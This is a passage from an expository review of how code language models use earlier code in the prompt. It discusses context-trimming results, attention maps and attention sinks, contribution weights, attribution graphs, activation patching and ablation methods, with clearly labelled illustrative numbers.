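The code in the unfinished file can also be more than the model needs. Yusuf, Caumartin and Costa (2025), in *Beyond More Context*, cut the prefix and suffix down to the nearest enclosing block, such as the function or class around the cursor. They did this for a competition that JetBrains and the AI company Mistral ran to find better ways of choosing context. As Ustalov, Bezzubov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion*, contestants supplied the context and the organisers averaged the chrF scores of three models: Mellum 4B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Codestral 22B. On the practice tasks, where chrF runs from 0 to 1, the results were:

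| Prompt | Python | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|
| Full prefix and suffix | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Full prefix and suffix, five retrieved chunks | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Trimmed prefix and suffix, five retrieved chunks | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Yusuf and colleagues report that trimming improved completion in both languages compared with the first row, but the retrieved chunks account for all of the gain in Python and about half of it in Kotlin. The practice set had only 47 Python tasks and 30 Kotlin tasks. On 247 further Python tasks, the average was 0.56 with or without trimming. A more cautious reading is that these models lose little when the rest of the file is removed, as long as the prompt contains relevant chunks.

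Ciniselli and colleagues cut further, keeping only the six statements nearest the gap instead of the whole Java method, and their model got 19.48% fewer completions right. With four statements, it got 22.24% fewer right. This is compatible with the result from Yusuf and colleagues, who always kept the enclosing block and added retrieved code. Together, the two studies suggest that the function around the cursor contains information that is hard to replace, such as its parameters and local variables, while retrieval can often make up for the rest of the file.

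Prompt limits may also have distorted some of the competition's results. Mellum's Python score was 0.69 with five chunks but only 0.57 with twenty, almost the same as its 0.56 with none. Yusuf and colleagues put the most relevant chunks first, and the competition's software cut long prompts from the left, so it removed the best chunks first. Mellum accepts about 8,000 tokens. Codestral, which had a limit of 16,000 in the competition, only fell from 0.69 to 0.66. Truncation could explain much of this pattern, although Mellum may also be worse at ignoring irrelevant code.

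### The order and distance of definitions

Real projects are poorly suited to measuring distance, because nearby code also tends to be more relevant. Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation Models*, used artificial functions that they could place anywhere in the prompt. Their two-step task has this form:

```python
def value():
    return "qmtrwa"

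def key():
    return value()

assert key() ==
```

The model has to complete the last line with the string. The real prompts used random function names and strings so that the model couldn't rely on what it had learned in training. Unrelated functions filled the space between the relevant ones, and up to five distractors had the same form as `key` and `value`. Assogba and Ren also forced each answer to begin with a quotation mark, because the models sometimes wrote `key() == key()`, which is correct but useless. They estimated how often at least one of three attempts would be right.

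With prompts of about 4,000 tokens and five distractors, StarCoderBase-7B succeeded 87% of the time when `value` came before `key`, but 34% of the time when `key` came first. The order makes no difference when Python runs the code, since both functions exist by the time the assertion runs. Assogba and Ren found the same tendency in all five models they tested, which had 1 billion to 15.5 billion parameters. The models also did better when the two functions were close together.

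A plausible explanation is that information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. If `value` comes first, the model can retrieve its string while processing `key` and store it there for use at the final line. If `key` comes first, the vectors at `key` can't contain the string, which appears only later. The model then has to locate `key`, identify its call to `value`, and locate `value`, all within a limited number of layers. Assogba and Ren did not look inside the models, so their experiment cannot confirm this.

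Accuracy improved when comments stated which function calls which. In a harder version with three functions, average accuracy across the models rose from 32.1% to 64.6% when each function had a comment naming the functions that call it. Comments naming the functions it calls raised the average only to 39.1%. A comment naming the callers puts the name from the assertion right above the function that contains the string, so the model no longer needs to follow the chain of calls.

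Distance had a much sharper effect on Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B. Their attention heads use a sliding window, so each layer can read only about the last 4,000 positions. Information could travel further by moving part of the way in each layer, but both models failed even the simplest version of the task, with just one function, when that function was more than about 4,000 tokens back. If deleting a distant span has no effect on such a model, the span may have been out of reach.

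### Recalling code and recalling what it does

A model may be able to repeat a function from its prompt without being able to work out what the function returns. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, call these abilities lexical and semantic recall. They tested lexical recall by asking models to copy a whole function or a single line exactly. For semantic recall they created SemTrace, which asks for the output of functions like this one:

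```python
def f(x):
    arr = [0, 0, 0, 0]
    arr[2] = x - 17
    arr[0] = x + 60
    arr[3] = x - 45
    arr[1] = x + 8
    return arr
```

For `x = 50` the answer is `[110, 58, 33, 5]`. The constants are random, so the model can't guess them from the function's name or from common usage. Each line sets one element, so a wrong element shows which line the model got wrong. The functions in the actual test have 4 to 10 such lines, and Štorek and colleagues placed each one among 20 to 80 unrelated functions of about 200 tokens each.

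Štorek and colleagues tested ten models, most of which could copy a whole function from anywhere in the prompt. Copying a single line was harder, and accuracy fell by as much as 36.42% on average with 80 unrelated functions. They suggest that some models recall a line mainly by continuing from the lines before it.

Accuracy dropped much more on SemTrace. For DeepSeek Coder V2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, it fell by up to 54 percentage points on average as the prompt grew and the function moved towards the middle or later part of the prompt. Success at copying lines did not predict success on SemTrace. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and Gemma 3 27B copied single lines reliably but did much worse on SemTrace, while Llama 3.3 70B was weaker at copying lines but did comparatively well on SemTrace. This may be because attention heads can copy text token by token without the model computing anything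 from it.

However, SemTrace tests arithmetic as well as recall. When the function was near the middle, Llama 3.3 70B more often gave answers such as `81 - 43` instead of `38`. It had found the right line but not finished the calculation. GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect at every position with two-digit numbers, but its accuracy with four-digit numbers dropped by up to 31 points depending on position. Štorek and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the two-digit sums. If so, distance may interfere more with calculating from a line than with finding it, and "semantic recall" would be a slightly misleading name for what SemTrace measures.

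### Why function bodies matter in some tasks and not in others

Removing most function bodies hardly affected the models in the pruning experiment, yet a model could not solve SemTrace or the key retrieval tasks without them. The main reason is that the tasks ask for different things. Consider two unfinished lines in a file that imports `count_words`:

```python
n = count_
assert count_words("to be or not to be") ==
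```

To complete the first line, a model needs the function's name and parameters, which are in the signature. If someone changes the body from `len(text.split())` to `len(set(text.split()))`, which counts each different word once, the best completion of the first line stays the same, but the correct answer to the second changes from 6 to 4. Only the body shows this change. The name and docstring still suggest 6, and Abdelsalam and colleagues study this kind of conflict.

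CrossCodeEval tasks are often like the first line. Zhang and colleagues list errors such as calls to methods that don't exist and calls with the wrong arguments, and signatures can prevent many of these. SemTrace and key retrieval are like the second line. The Pharo tasks fall in between, because the missing tokens could be part of a call or of an expression that also occurs in a related method.

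Different scoring methods add to the apparent disagreement between studies. If including a function body makes a completion nearly right instead of half right, chrF rises but the number of exact matches does not. Test suites measure only how the code behaves. So one study can report a small effect and another a large one even if the models used the code in the same way.

One could compare the two uses of a body directly by changing only the line to complete and keeping the file and the edit the same. If changing `len(text.split())` to `len(set(text.split()))` affects the model's prediction of the second line but not the first, the model is using the body when it is relevant. If the change affects both predictions equally, the model is probably reacting to the unusual code.

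### Interpreting a drop, or no drop

If accuracy falls when a span is removed, something in that span mattered, but the drop alone doesn't show what. Deleting a function body removes both its meaning and identifiers that the model might copy. In the Pharo study, a model that copied an expression from a related method could lose as much accuracy when that method was removed as a model that understood what the method did. Renaming the method's variables would help distinguish the two cases, since it would hurt copying more.

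If accuracy doesn't fall when code is removed, the model may have found the same information elsewhere, including in its training. Štorek and colleagues tested this with CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions. They deleted every possible combination of lines below each signature, which produced 71,994 incomplete functions, and asked models to predict inputs or outputs of the original functions. With half the lines missing, accuracy fell by 44.15% for inputs and 59.74% for outputs, much less than the success rate fell when they ran the incomplete functions in Python. The models must often have guessed what the missing lines did, or reached the right answer without them.

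Removing two spans separately and then together can reveal whether one covers for the other. In the `count_words` file, a researcher could take out the docstring, rename the function `process`, and replace its body with a call to an unknown function. The logit differences between ` >` and ` in` might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Name | Body | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| `count_words` | Original | 2.8 |
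| `count_words` | Uninformative | 2.5 |
| `process` | Original | 2.4 |
| `process` | Uninformative | 0.6 |

Removing the information in the body causes a loss of 0.3, and removing the name causes a loss of 0.4. Removing both causes a loss of 2.2, about three times the 0.7 expected if their contributions were independent, so each can largely replace the other. Testing them only separately would therefore understate how much they matter. The remaining 0.6 would have to come from something else, such as the habit of writing a comparison after a call.

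Testing all combinations of ten spans takes 1,024 prompts per file, and each additional span doubles that number. Even a complete set of results would show only how the prediction depends on the text. The results could be the same for a model that reads the function body when it reaches the call and for one that had already stored "returns a number" at the function's name.

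## What attention weights and attribution scores show about earlier code

Attention weights can suggest which spans and attention heads to test, and they take almost no extra computation to obtain because the model computes them on every run. A high weight on a span doesn't establish that the prediction relies on it, even though the weights look like a direct record of how information from the span reaches the prediction.

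### Reading an attention map

An attention map is a square table for one head, with a row and a column for every token. The number in row *i* and column *j* is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. Each row adds up to 1, and every entry above the diagonal is zero. To see where a head gets information for predicting ` >` in the example file, you read the row of the token just before it, the closing bracket. The row of ` >` itself is used to predict the token after it.

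A bright vertical stripe in the attention map means many tokens attend to the same position. A bright diagonal line means each token attends to a position a fixed distance back, which can happen when code repeats and a head attends to the earlier copy.

StarCoder2 3B produces 720 attention maps for every prompt, and the 15B version produces 1,920. *TokenScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting code models, can show the weights of each head or combine them over syntactic units. *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) condenses all the maps into one, either by averaging over heads and layers or by taking the maximum. If one head out of 720 gives a token a weight of 0.9, that weight adds only about 0.001 to the average, but the maximum will be at least 0.9.

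Paltenghi and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 25 developers as they answered questions about code, and gave the same questions to three models. For the largest model, CodeGen 16B, the correlation between its attention and where the developers looked was 0.23. Even a much higher correlation would show only that the model attends to the same code the developers look at, not that its answer depends on that code.

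### Why a high weight is not proof of use

A large weight on a very small value vector adds very little to a head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) made this point about the size of the vectors. Their direction matters too, because two vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel out. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors:

```
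c(i,j) = [ o(i) · a(i,j) v(j) ] / |o(i)|²
       = a(i,j) × |v(j)| / |o(i)| × cos( v(j), o(i) )
```

Here *a(i,j)* is the attention weight, *v(j)* is the value at position *j* after being projected into the residual stream, and *o(i)* is the head's output. The contributions in each row add up to 1, but individual contributions can be negative.

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token of the file and 20% to `len`, and their values are single numbers, −0.1 and 2. The output is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 2 = 0.32. The first token contributes −0.08, or −25% of the output, and `len` contributes 0.40, or 125%. Someone who saw only the attention map might conclude that `len` hardly mattered.

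Cunningham and Cirone tested their measure on four general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the values of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted ordinary prose and maths problems. Raw attention was the worst at identifying which tokens mattered, and contribution weights were the best. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight explained 45% of the variation in contribution for tokens after the first, but only 8% for the first token. They did not test code. Contribution weights also measure a token's share of the attention output rather than its effect on a particular prediction, so a token could supply most of that output and still raise the logits of ` >` and ` in` equally.

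#### Idle attention to the first token

The first token often gets most of the attention, whatever the prompt contains. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for this. It found that the last token of a 4,096-token input often gave more than half its attention to the first token in all but the two lowest layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the first token on a typical prompt.

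A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the context is relevant to it. The first token is a convenient place for the unneeded weight. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that this token can't receive information from any other token. Its values are also unusually small, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), so attending to it changes the residual stream very little. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token.

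The first token still has some effect on predictions, however. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank its value vectors towards zero in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. These vectors point partly in the opposite direction to those of other tokens, and Cunningham and Cirone think they cancel out the small amounts that many weak attention weights would otherwise add.

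*TypePilot* (2025), a study of secure code generation in Scala, sets the weights on the first two tokens to zero before displaying an attention map, since both are special markers. If a prompt has no such marker, the first token of the code can receive the high weights instead. In the example file that token is `def`, so the function definition would look important just because it comes first. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that idle heads in Llama 2 7B and OLMo also attend to the first delimiter, such as a full stop or semicolon, at least in prose.

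It is better not to rescale the remaining weights after removing the first token. Rescaling would make a head that puts 99% of its attention on the first token and 1% on `len` seem to attend only to `len`.

#### Positions that hold information from elsewhere

Above the first layer, a position's vector can contain information from any earlier token. *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) found that code models mostly direct their strongest attention to line breaks rather than keywords, leaving aside the first few tokens. It suggests that early layers collect information at these positions and deeper layers read it from there. In the example file, the line break after `return len(text.split())` could hold the information that the function returns a number. A strong weight on that line break might mean that the model is using the function body, even if the weight on `len` is close to zero.

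A line break in this role is a carrier token, meaning a token between the span and the prediction whose internal state carries the relevant information. The map can't show what information the line break carries, or whether any of it is relevant.

### Which token relations attention encodes

Older research compared attention maps with the structure of code. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) showed that the results depend heavily on the definition of strong attention. Earlier studies counted only weights above 0.3, which excluded more than 99.5% of all weights. Each row of an attention map adds up to 1, so at most three tokens per row can pass that threshold. Most of the weights that did pass matched a syntactic relation. However, some of these models read code in both directions, and the heads that scored best often just attended to the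 next token, which nearly always has a syntactic relation to the current one. With a threshold of 0.05, the maps matched the code's structure better overall.

Anand and colleagues examined models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 pieces of Python code. In the best head of each layer, they found strong attention for 30% to 40% of syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations, which connect variables whose values depend on one another. Attention linked keywords and punctuation to each other, and names to each other, but rarely linked the two groups. In `if ignore is None`, for example, a head in CodeBERT attended from `if` to `is` but not to `ignore`. The researchers concluded that the models can't properly follow a program's flow.

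That conclusion goes too far. Information about `ignore` could reach `if` in two steps through `is`, or through another head. In a left-to-right model, `if` can't attend to `ignore` because `ignore` comes later, but a later token can attend to both. The larger models also encoded fewer relations by this measure even when they did better on benchmarks. Anand and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, but the measure may miss much of what larger models do, and they did not change any attention weights to find out.

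### Learning from thousands of attention maps

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used syntax trees to find completion tasks of the same kind in real Java files, such as predicting a name, a number, an operator, a closing bracket or the end of a line. They ran StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters on these tasks, with exactly 256 tokens of context, and did not decide in advance which relations to look for.

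AP-MAE is a vision model trained to fill in hidden parts of attention maps, which it treats as greyscale images. It produces a compact description of each map, and these descriptions were used to group each head's maps by appearance. Each StarCoder2 prediction could then be represented as a list of group labels, one per head. For each task, a classifier was trained to judge from this list alone whether the prediction was correct.

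The classifiers were right about 55% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the predictions were correct by design. Accuracy was highest for predictions of the end of a line, at just over 70% for the 15B model. For names, Boolean values and strings, it was only 55% to 60%, about the same as for randomly chosen stretches of code. Attention patterns therefore contain some information about whether a prediction is correct, but not much in the tasks where a model might copy a name from earlier code.

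Katzy and colleagues then ranked the heads by their influence on the classifier and set the output of selected heads to zero. They tested this on 1,000 predictions that had been correct and 1,000 that had been wrong. The largest gain was for line endings in the 15B model, where the number of correct predictions rose by 271. This is the reported gain of up to 13.6%, an increase in accuracy from 50% to about 63.6% on this artificially balanced set. They tried removing many different numbers of heads, and this was the best result. For strings, the largest gain was 112 predictions, in the 3B model.

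Removing too many heads made the model fail completely. In the 3B model, removing 100 or 200 of the 720 heads, depending on which end of the ranking they came from, made every correct prediction on strings wrong and fixed none of the wrong ones. Removing random heads caused a more gradual decline, so the ranking found heads that matter.

But it didn't show whether a head helps or hurts accuracy. Removing a few heads improved accuracy whether the classifier associated them with correct predictions or with wrong ones. Katzy and colleagues suspect that several circuits compete to make the prediction and that removing some heads resolves the competition, but they have not tested this. They present AP-MAE as a way to choose heads for closer study that takes little compute. It classifies the overall shape of a map, so it can't by itself identify the signature or assignment that a prediction relied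 on.

### The smallest set of tokens that gives the same prediction

CodeQ looks for earlier tokens that are sufficient for a prediction. Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025), in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, define the explanation of a token as the smallest subset of the earlier tokens from which the model would still predict it. Checking every subset would take far too long, so CodeQ builds one step by step:

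1. Start with no tokens.
2. Try each earlier token and keep the one that makes the target most probable.
3. Add whichever remaining token raises the target's probability most.
4. Stop when the target becomes the model's top prediction.

For ` >` in the example file, the result might be `if`, `count` and `_words`. An ordinary model is not trained on code with most of its tokens missing, so Palacio and colleagues first trained their model further on text with tokens removed at random. The explanations therefore describe this adapted model, which may behave differently from the original.

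Palacio and colleagues applied CodeQ to codeparrot-small, a Python model with 110 million parameters, and sorted the selected tokens by type. Indentation and punctuation appeared in the explanations far more often than conditional logic. They take this as a sign that the model may base its predictions on meaningless parts of the code.

A less worrying explanation is that Python code contains much more indentation and punctuation than conditionals, so these tokens have more chances to be selected. Indentation also has meaning in Python, since it determines which block a line belongs to. The most frequent types of token also tended to have slightly lower probability scores than the rarest ones. A line break that receives strong attention can stand in for the rest of its line, but a line break in a CodeQ explanation can't, because the model receives only the selected tokens.

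In the same study, 37 developers and researchers chose the tokens they thought were responsible for a prediction. For code completion, their choices had an overlap score of only 0.074 with CodeQ's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the number of tokens that both chose divided by the number that either chose. This shows that CodeQ's explanations differ from human ones, but not which are closer to what the model does. Codeparrot-small solved only 3.8% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark on its first attempt, so its behavior is weak evidence about current models.

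A sufficient set can also leave out code that the model uses. If the name `count_words` is enough to predict ` >`, CodeQ can stop before it reaches the function body, even if the body would also be enough. Step 3 can miss two tokens that are useful only together, because it adds tokens one at a time.

### Attention to test cases and problem descriptions

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, combined attention weights with a method for taking internal states apart. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so their activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a residual stream vector as a sum of learned directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

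```
features       = threshold( x · W_enc + b_enc )
reconstruction = features · W_dec + b_dec
```

The threshold sets weak features to zero. Training rewards a close match between the reconstruction and the original vector *x*, and penalises the number of active features. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable property of the text.

Tahimic and Cheng gave Gemma-2-2b short Python problems. Each prompt contained a description, three test cases and the comment `# Solution:`. They looked for features that were active mainly before correct solutions or mainly before incorrect ones. They then steered the model by adding such a feature's direction to the residual stream, and measured how attention changed at the last token of the prompt.

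Steering with the "correct" feature raised the test cases' share of attention by 14.60 percentage points, and steering with the "incorrect" feature lowered it by 12.69 points. The problem description's share fell by less than 8 points in both cases. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to test cases instead of problem descriptions, and they recommend prioritising examples in prompts.

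These numbers are changes caused by steering, so they don't show which part of the prompt normally gets more attention. More attention to the tests also didn't reliably go with better code. Steering with the "correct" feature fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. The "incorrect" feature needed a steering strength about ten times as large and made the model repeat the digit 8, so attention to the tests may have dropped because steering disrupted the model in general.

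The test cases also contain the name of the function to write and show what arguments it takes, so the model can use them even if it doesn't use the expected results. Changing only the expected results, and separately only the description, would better test what the model relies on.

### Attribution graphs

An attention map covers only one head in one layer, while an attribution graph is meant to trace the whole route from the prompt tokens to the logit of the predicted token. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such graphs to look for errors in generated code.

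The graphs depend on transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains the difference: a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a state, while a transcoder imitates what a feed-forward layer does to its input. Building a graph takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the factors that rescale its vectors.
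2. Replace each feed-forward layer with its transcoder, and add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the output stays the same.
3. Keep the recorded attention weights and rescaling factors fixed. The influence of one feature on a later one is now its activation times the strength of the connection between them.
4. Work backwards from the chosen logit and remove features and connections with little influence.

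In the example file, one path might lead from `len` to a "returns a number" feature at the following line break, and then to ` >`. Such a graph would suggest what information the model stores at the line break, which an attention map would not.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why a head attended to one position rather than another. If changing `len` to `max` makes a head attend to a different position, the original graph can't be used to predict that change. Large error terms are also a reason for caution, because they represent computation that the features don't explain.

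He and colleagues built a graph for each line that Gemma-2-2B-it wrote in solutions to short programming problems. They reduced each graph to a set of statistics, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to detect wrong lines. GPT-4o supplied the labels for right and wrong lines. The table shows how often the classifier would rank a random wrong line as more suspicious than a random correct one, where guessing gives 50%:

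| Language of the test code | Trained on the same language | Best result after training on another language | Model's confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.89% | 55.42% | 51.25% |
| Java | 68.06% | 62.15% | 56.29% |
| C++ | 72.21% | 59.33% | 54.06% |

The graphs contain more information about errors than the model's confidence does, at least within one programming language. Most of that advantage disappears when the language changes, although He et al. describe the signals as robust across languages. The classifier is also far from practical use, because to catch 95% of the wrong lines in Python, it would have to flag about 78% of the correct ones too.

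Statistics about a graph's shape don't identify the earlier code behind an error, but one example from He and colleagues goes further. In a binary search, the model wrote `high = mid`, which can cause an endless loop, instead of `high = mid - 1`. The researchers traced the mistake to one feature, and when they set that feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line. This shows that the feature affected this prediction, but one example can't confirm their interpretation of it as "greedy matching".

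### Choosing what to test next

These methods are most useful when there are too many spans or heads to test them all. For the `count_words` file, they could suggest the following experiments:

| Method | What it can nominate | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and contribution weights | Heads that read from the function body or the line break after it | Remove those heads and compare the logits of ` >` and ` in` |
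| AP-MAE | Heads that matter across many similar completions | Remove a few at a time, on new examples |
| CodeQ | Tokens that are enough to predict ` >` | Change them in the full file, alone and together with the body |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature that might represent "returns a number" | Suppress it and see whether ` >` loses its lead |
| Attribution graph | A route from `len` to ` >`, including carrier tokens | Copy states along the route from the `max` version by activation patching |

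It helps to compute the weights for both paired prompts, `len` and `max`. A head with the same attention weights in both can still pass on the difference between them, because the values it copies may have changed. Each test should also include an equal number of randomly chosen heads or features, as Katzy and colleagues did with heads, because removing almost any part of a model can change its predictions a little.

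## Activation patching: finding where earlier code enters the prediction

If replacing `len` with `max` changes the prediction, the model relies on the function body. Activation patching can then show where the model stores that information and how it reaches the end of the prompt, which the edit alone can't show. A researcher copies one internal state from a run on one version of the file into a run on the other. If the prediction moves towards the one made in the run that supplied the state, that state carried part of the difference between the two versions.

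### The procedure

The prompt that supplies the state is the source, and the prompt that receives it is the destination. Here the source is the `len` file, where ` >` should win, and the destination is the `max` file, where ` in` should win:

1. Run the model on both files and record the logits of ` >` and ` in`.
2. Store the internal states of the source run.
3. Run the destination file again. At one chosen layer and position, overwrite the state with the stored one.
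4. Let the model finish the run, so that all later layers compute with the copied state.
5. Measure the logit difference between ` >` and ` in`.
6. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two files that the patch closes:

```
recovery = (patched − destination) / (source − destination)
```

Each term is the logit difference in that run. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the source run, −1.0 in the destination run and 1.4 in the patched run. The recovery is (1.4 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 2.4 / 4.0 = 0.6. Recovery is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the source run's logit difference.

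Patching the residual stream at every layer and position gives a map like this one, again with invented numbers:

| State copied | `len` | Line break after the body | Closing bracket of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A third of the way up | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Two thirds of the way up | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After the last layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

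The first and last rows follow from how a transformer works. Before the first layer, only the edited token differs between the files, so copying its embedding turns the destination into the source. After the last layer, the logits depend only on the final position. The two middle rows are the informative ones because they show the line break acting as a carrier token. Abdelsalam and colleagues found a similar progression when names or comments contradicted the code. The scores in a map need not add up to 1, because the same information can count again at each layer it passes through.

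A small gap between source and destination inflates the score. If the source has a logit difference of 0.52 and the destination 0.50, a patch that adds only 0.04 gets a recovery of 2.0. In the example above, the same shift would get 0.01. To guard against this, Abdelsalam and colleagues repeated their analysis without runs where the gap was below 0.10 logits, and also tried cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.25. Pairs with almost no gap are of little use anyway, because the edit hardly changed the prediction and so left little effect to locate.

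### Which states to copy

The residual stream at a position includes everything that earlier layers have added there, so patching it can show that the information is present but not which component added it. Patching the output of one attention head tests whether that head added it.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream before smaller components, partly because the number of runs grows quickly. StarCoder2 3B has 30 layers and 720 attention heads. If 40 tokens lie between the edit and the prediction, a full map of the residual stream takes 1,200 patched runs per pair of prompts, and a map of every head at every position takes 28,800.

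Attribution patching is a faster approximation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, explains that it needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find out how each internal value affects the result:

```
estimated effect = (source state − destination state) · gradient
```

The gradient gives the change in the logit difference for a very small change in the state. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which is often wrong for attention. If a head puts 99% of its attention on one token, a small change to its query barely shifts that attention, while a large one could redirect it completely. So the components with the highest estimates still need to be tested with real patches.

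A researcher must also decide how many positions and layers to patch at once. If two tokens each hold half of the information, patching either one alone may do little. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models handle replaced or misspelled words, patches all the changed positions together and then all the unchanged ones. Comparing the two results can show at which layer the information moves from the changed positions to the others.

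In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching several neighbouring feed-forward layers together gave a clearer peak than patching them one at a time and adding up the effects. But the clearer peak is less precise, because it shows only that something in that group of layers matters.

### Why both directions matter

Denoising copies a state from the `len` file into the `max` file to test whether that state is sufficient to bring ` >` back. Noising copies in the other direction to test whether ` >` depends on the original state in the `len` file. The two tests can give completely different results.

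Imagine two heads that carry information about the body to the end of the prompt. In one model, ` >` wins only if both heads carry the `len` version. In another, one head with the `len` version is enough. Patching a single head gives these recovery scores:

| Patch | The model needs both heads | Either head suffices |
|---|---|---|
| `len` state into the `max` file | 0 | 1 |
| `max` state into the `len` file | 1 | 0 |

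If the correct prediction requires both heads, restoring only one has no effect because the other still carries the wrong information, but spoiling one is enough to lose the prediction. If either head is sufficient, restoring one recovers the prediction, and spoiling one has no effect. In either case, a researcher who patches in only one direction could conclude that the heads don't matter.

A high score in the denoising direction also doesn't mean that the rest of the model is unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a state from a late layer already contains the results of all the earlier steps in its own run. Copying that state can restore the prediction even if the model needed those steps to produce it.

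Real models contain components that can replace one another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the three heads in GPT-2 small that complete the prompts about John and Mary by copying the name that occurs only once. Disabling all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Such backup is often less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original component would still have shown a noticeable effect.

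### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution without using a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which tests whether the model depends on that output at all. This test may be too broad, because a head could matter only because it adds the same vector on every prompt. Removing that vector would give later layers inputs they rarely get in normal use. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected this was the reason.

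Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across the prompts but keeps what they share, so the result depends on the choice of prompts. If every reference file for `count_words` contained a function that returns a number, the average would still contain that information, and the ablation could miss a head that carries it. Making half of the functions return something else would reduce this risk. Wang and colleagues took a similar precaution by averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so there was no correct answer to copy.

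As with spans of text, removing two components separately and then together shows how much one compensates for the loss of the other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) removes two small parts of a model's feed-forward weights that help it close an angle bracket after `< u , v`. The model gave `>` a probability of 0.547. Removing one part lowered this to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. These are drops in log-probability of 1.8, 1.2, and 3.6 bits. The joint drop is larger than the 3.0-bit sum of the separate drops, so the two parts compensate for each other slightly, but each also matters by itself.

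### Attention knockout

Researchers use patching and ablation to study what a state contains, and attention knockout to study how information moves from one position to another. For a knockout, they pick a position, a span and a few layers, and in those layers they set the position's attention scores for the span to minus infinity. After softmax, the span's weights are zero, and each head distributes its attention over the remaining positions.

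*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". The paper tested a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, blocking nine neighbouring layers at a time, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, blocking five. When the last position could not read the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. When it could not read the other words, the probability fell by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

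In the example file, a researcher would block the closing bracket of the call from attending to the `return` line. If the prediction didn't change, the function body could still matter, because its content might reach the bracket through the line break after the body. Blocking every later position from attending to the `return` line would prevent that too. If the blocking starts only in a middle layer, the information may already have moved to later positions.

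Removing a span from attention also increases the weights on other tokens, which can have its own effects. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) uses a variant that lets a position attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt. This should be less disruptive, because in the six models tested, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, the last position already gave these two tokens 64% to 80% of its attention on average.

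Their variant blocks attention to all the other tokens instead of one span, so it tests whether a layer's attention brings in anything that affects the prediction. Llama-3.1-8B often completed prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" as if the "not" were missing. Applying the block from a middle layer upwards raised its accuracy on such prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. Zhou and colleagues report the best result over all starting layers, so the gain is somewhat inflated, but it still suggests that some late attention heads made the answers worse.

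### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head's output, every later component that reads it can respond. The head might affect the prediction of ` >` directly, or it might change what a later head attends to. Path patching tests these possibilities separately by sending the patched output to only one receiver, such as the logits or the query of one later head. All other components receive the head's original output.

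Wang and colleagues developed the method to work backwards from the prediction. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly and found the three that copy the name. Then they looked for heads that affect the queries of those three and found four that make those three attend less to the repeated name.

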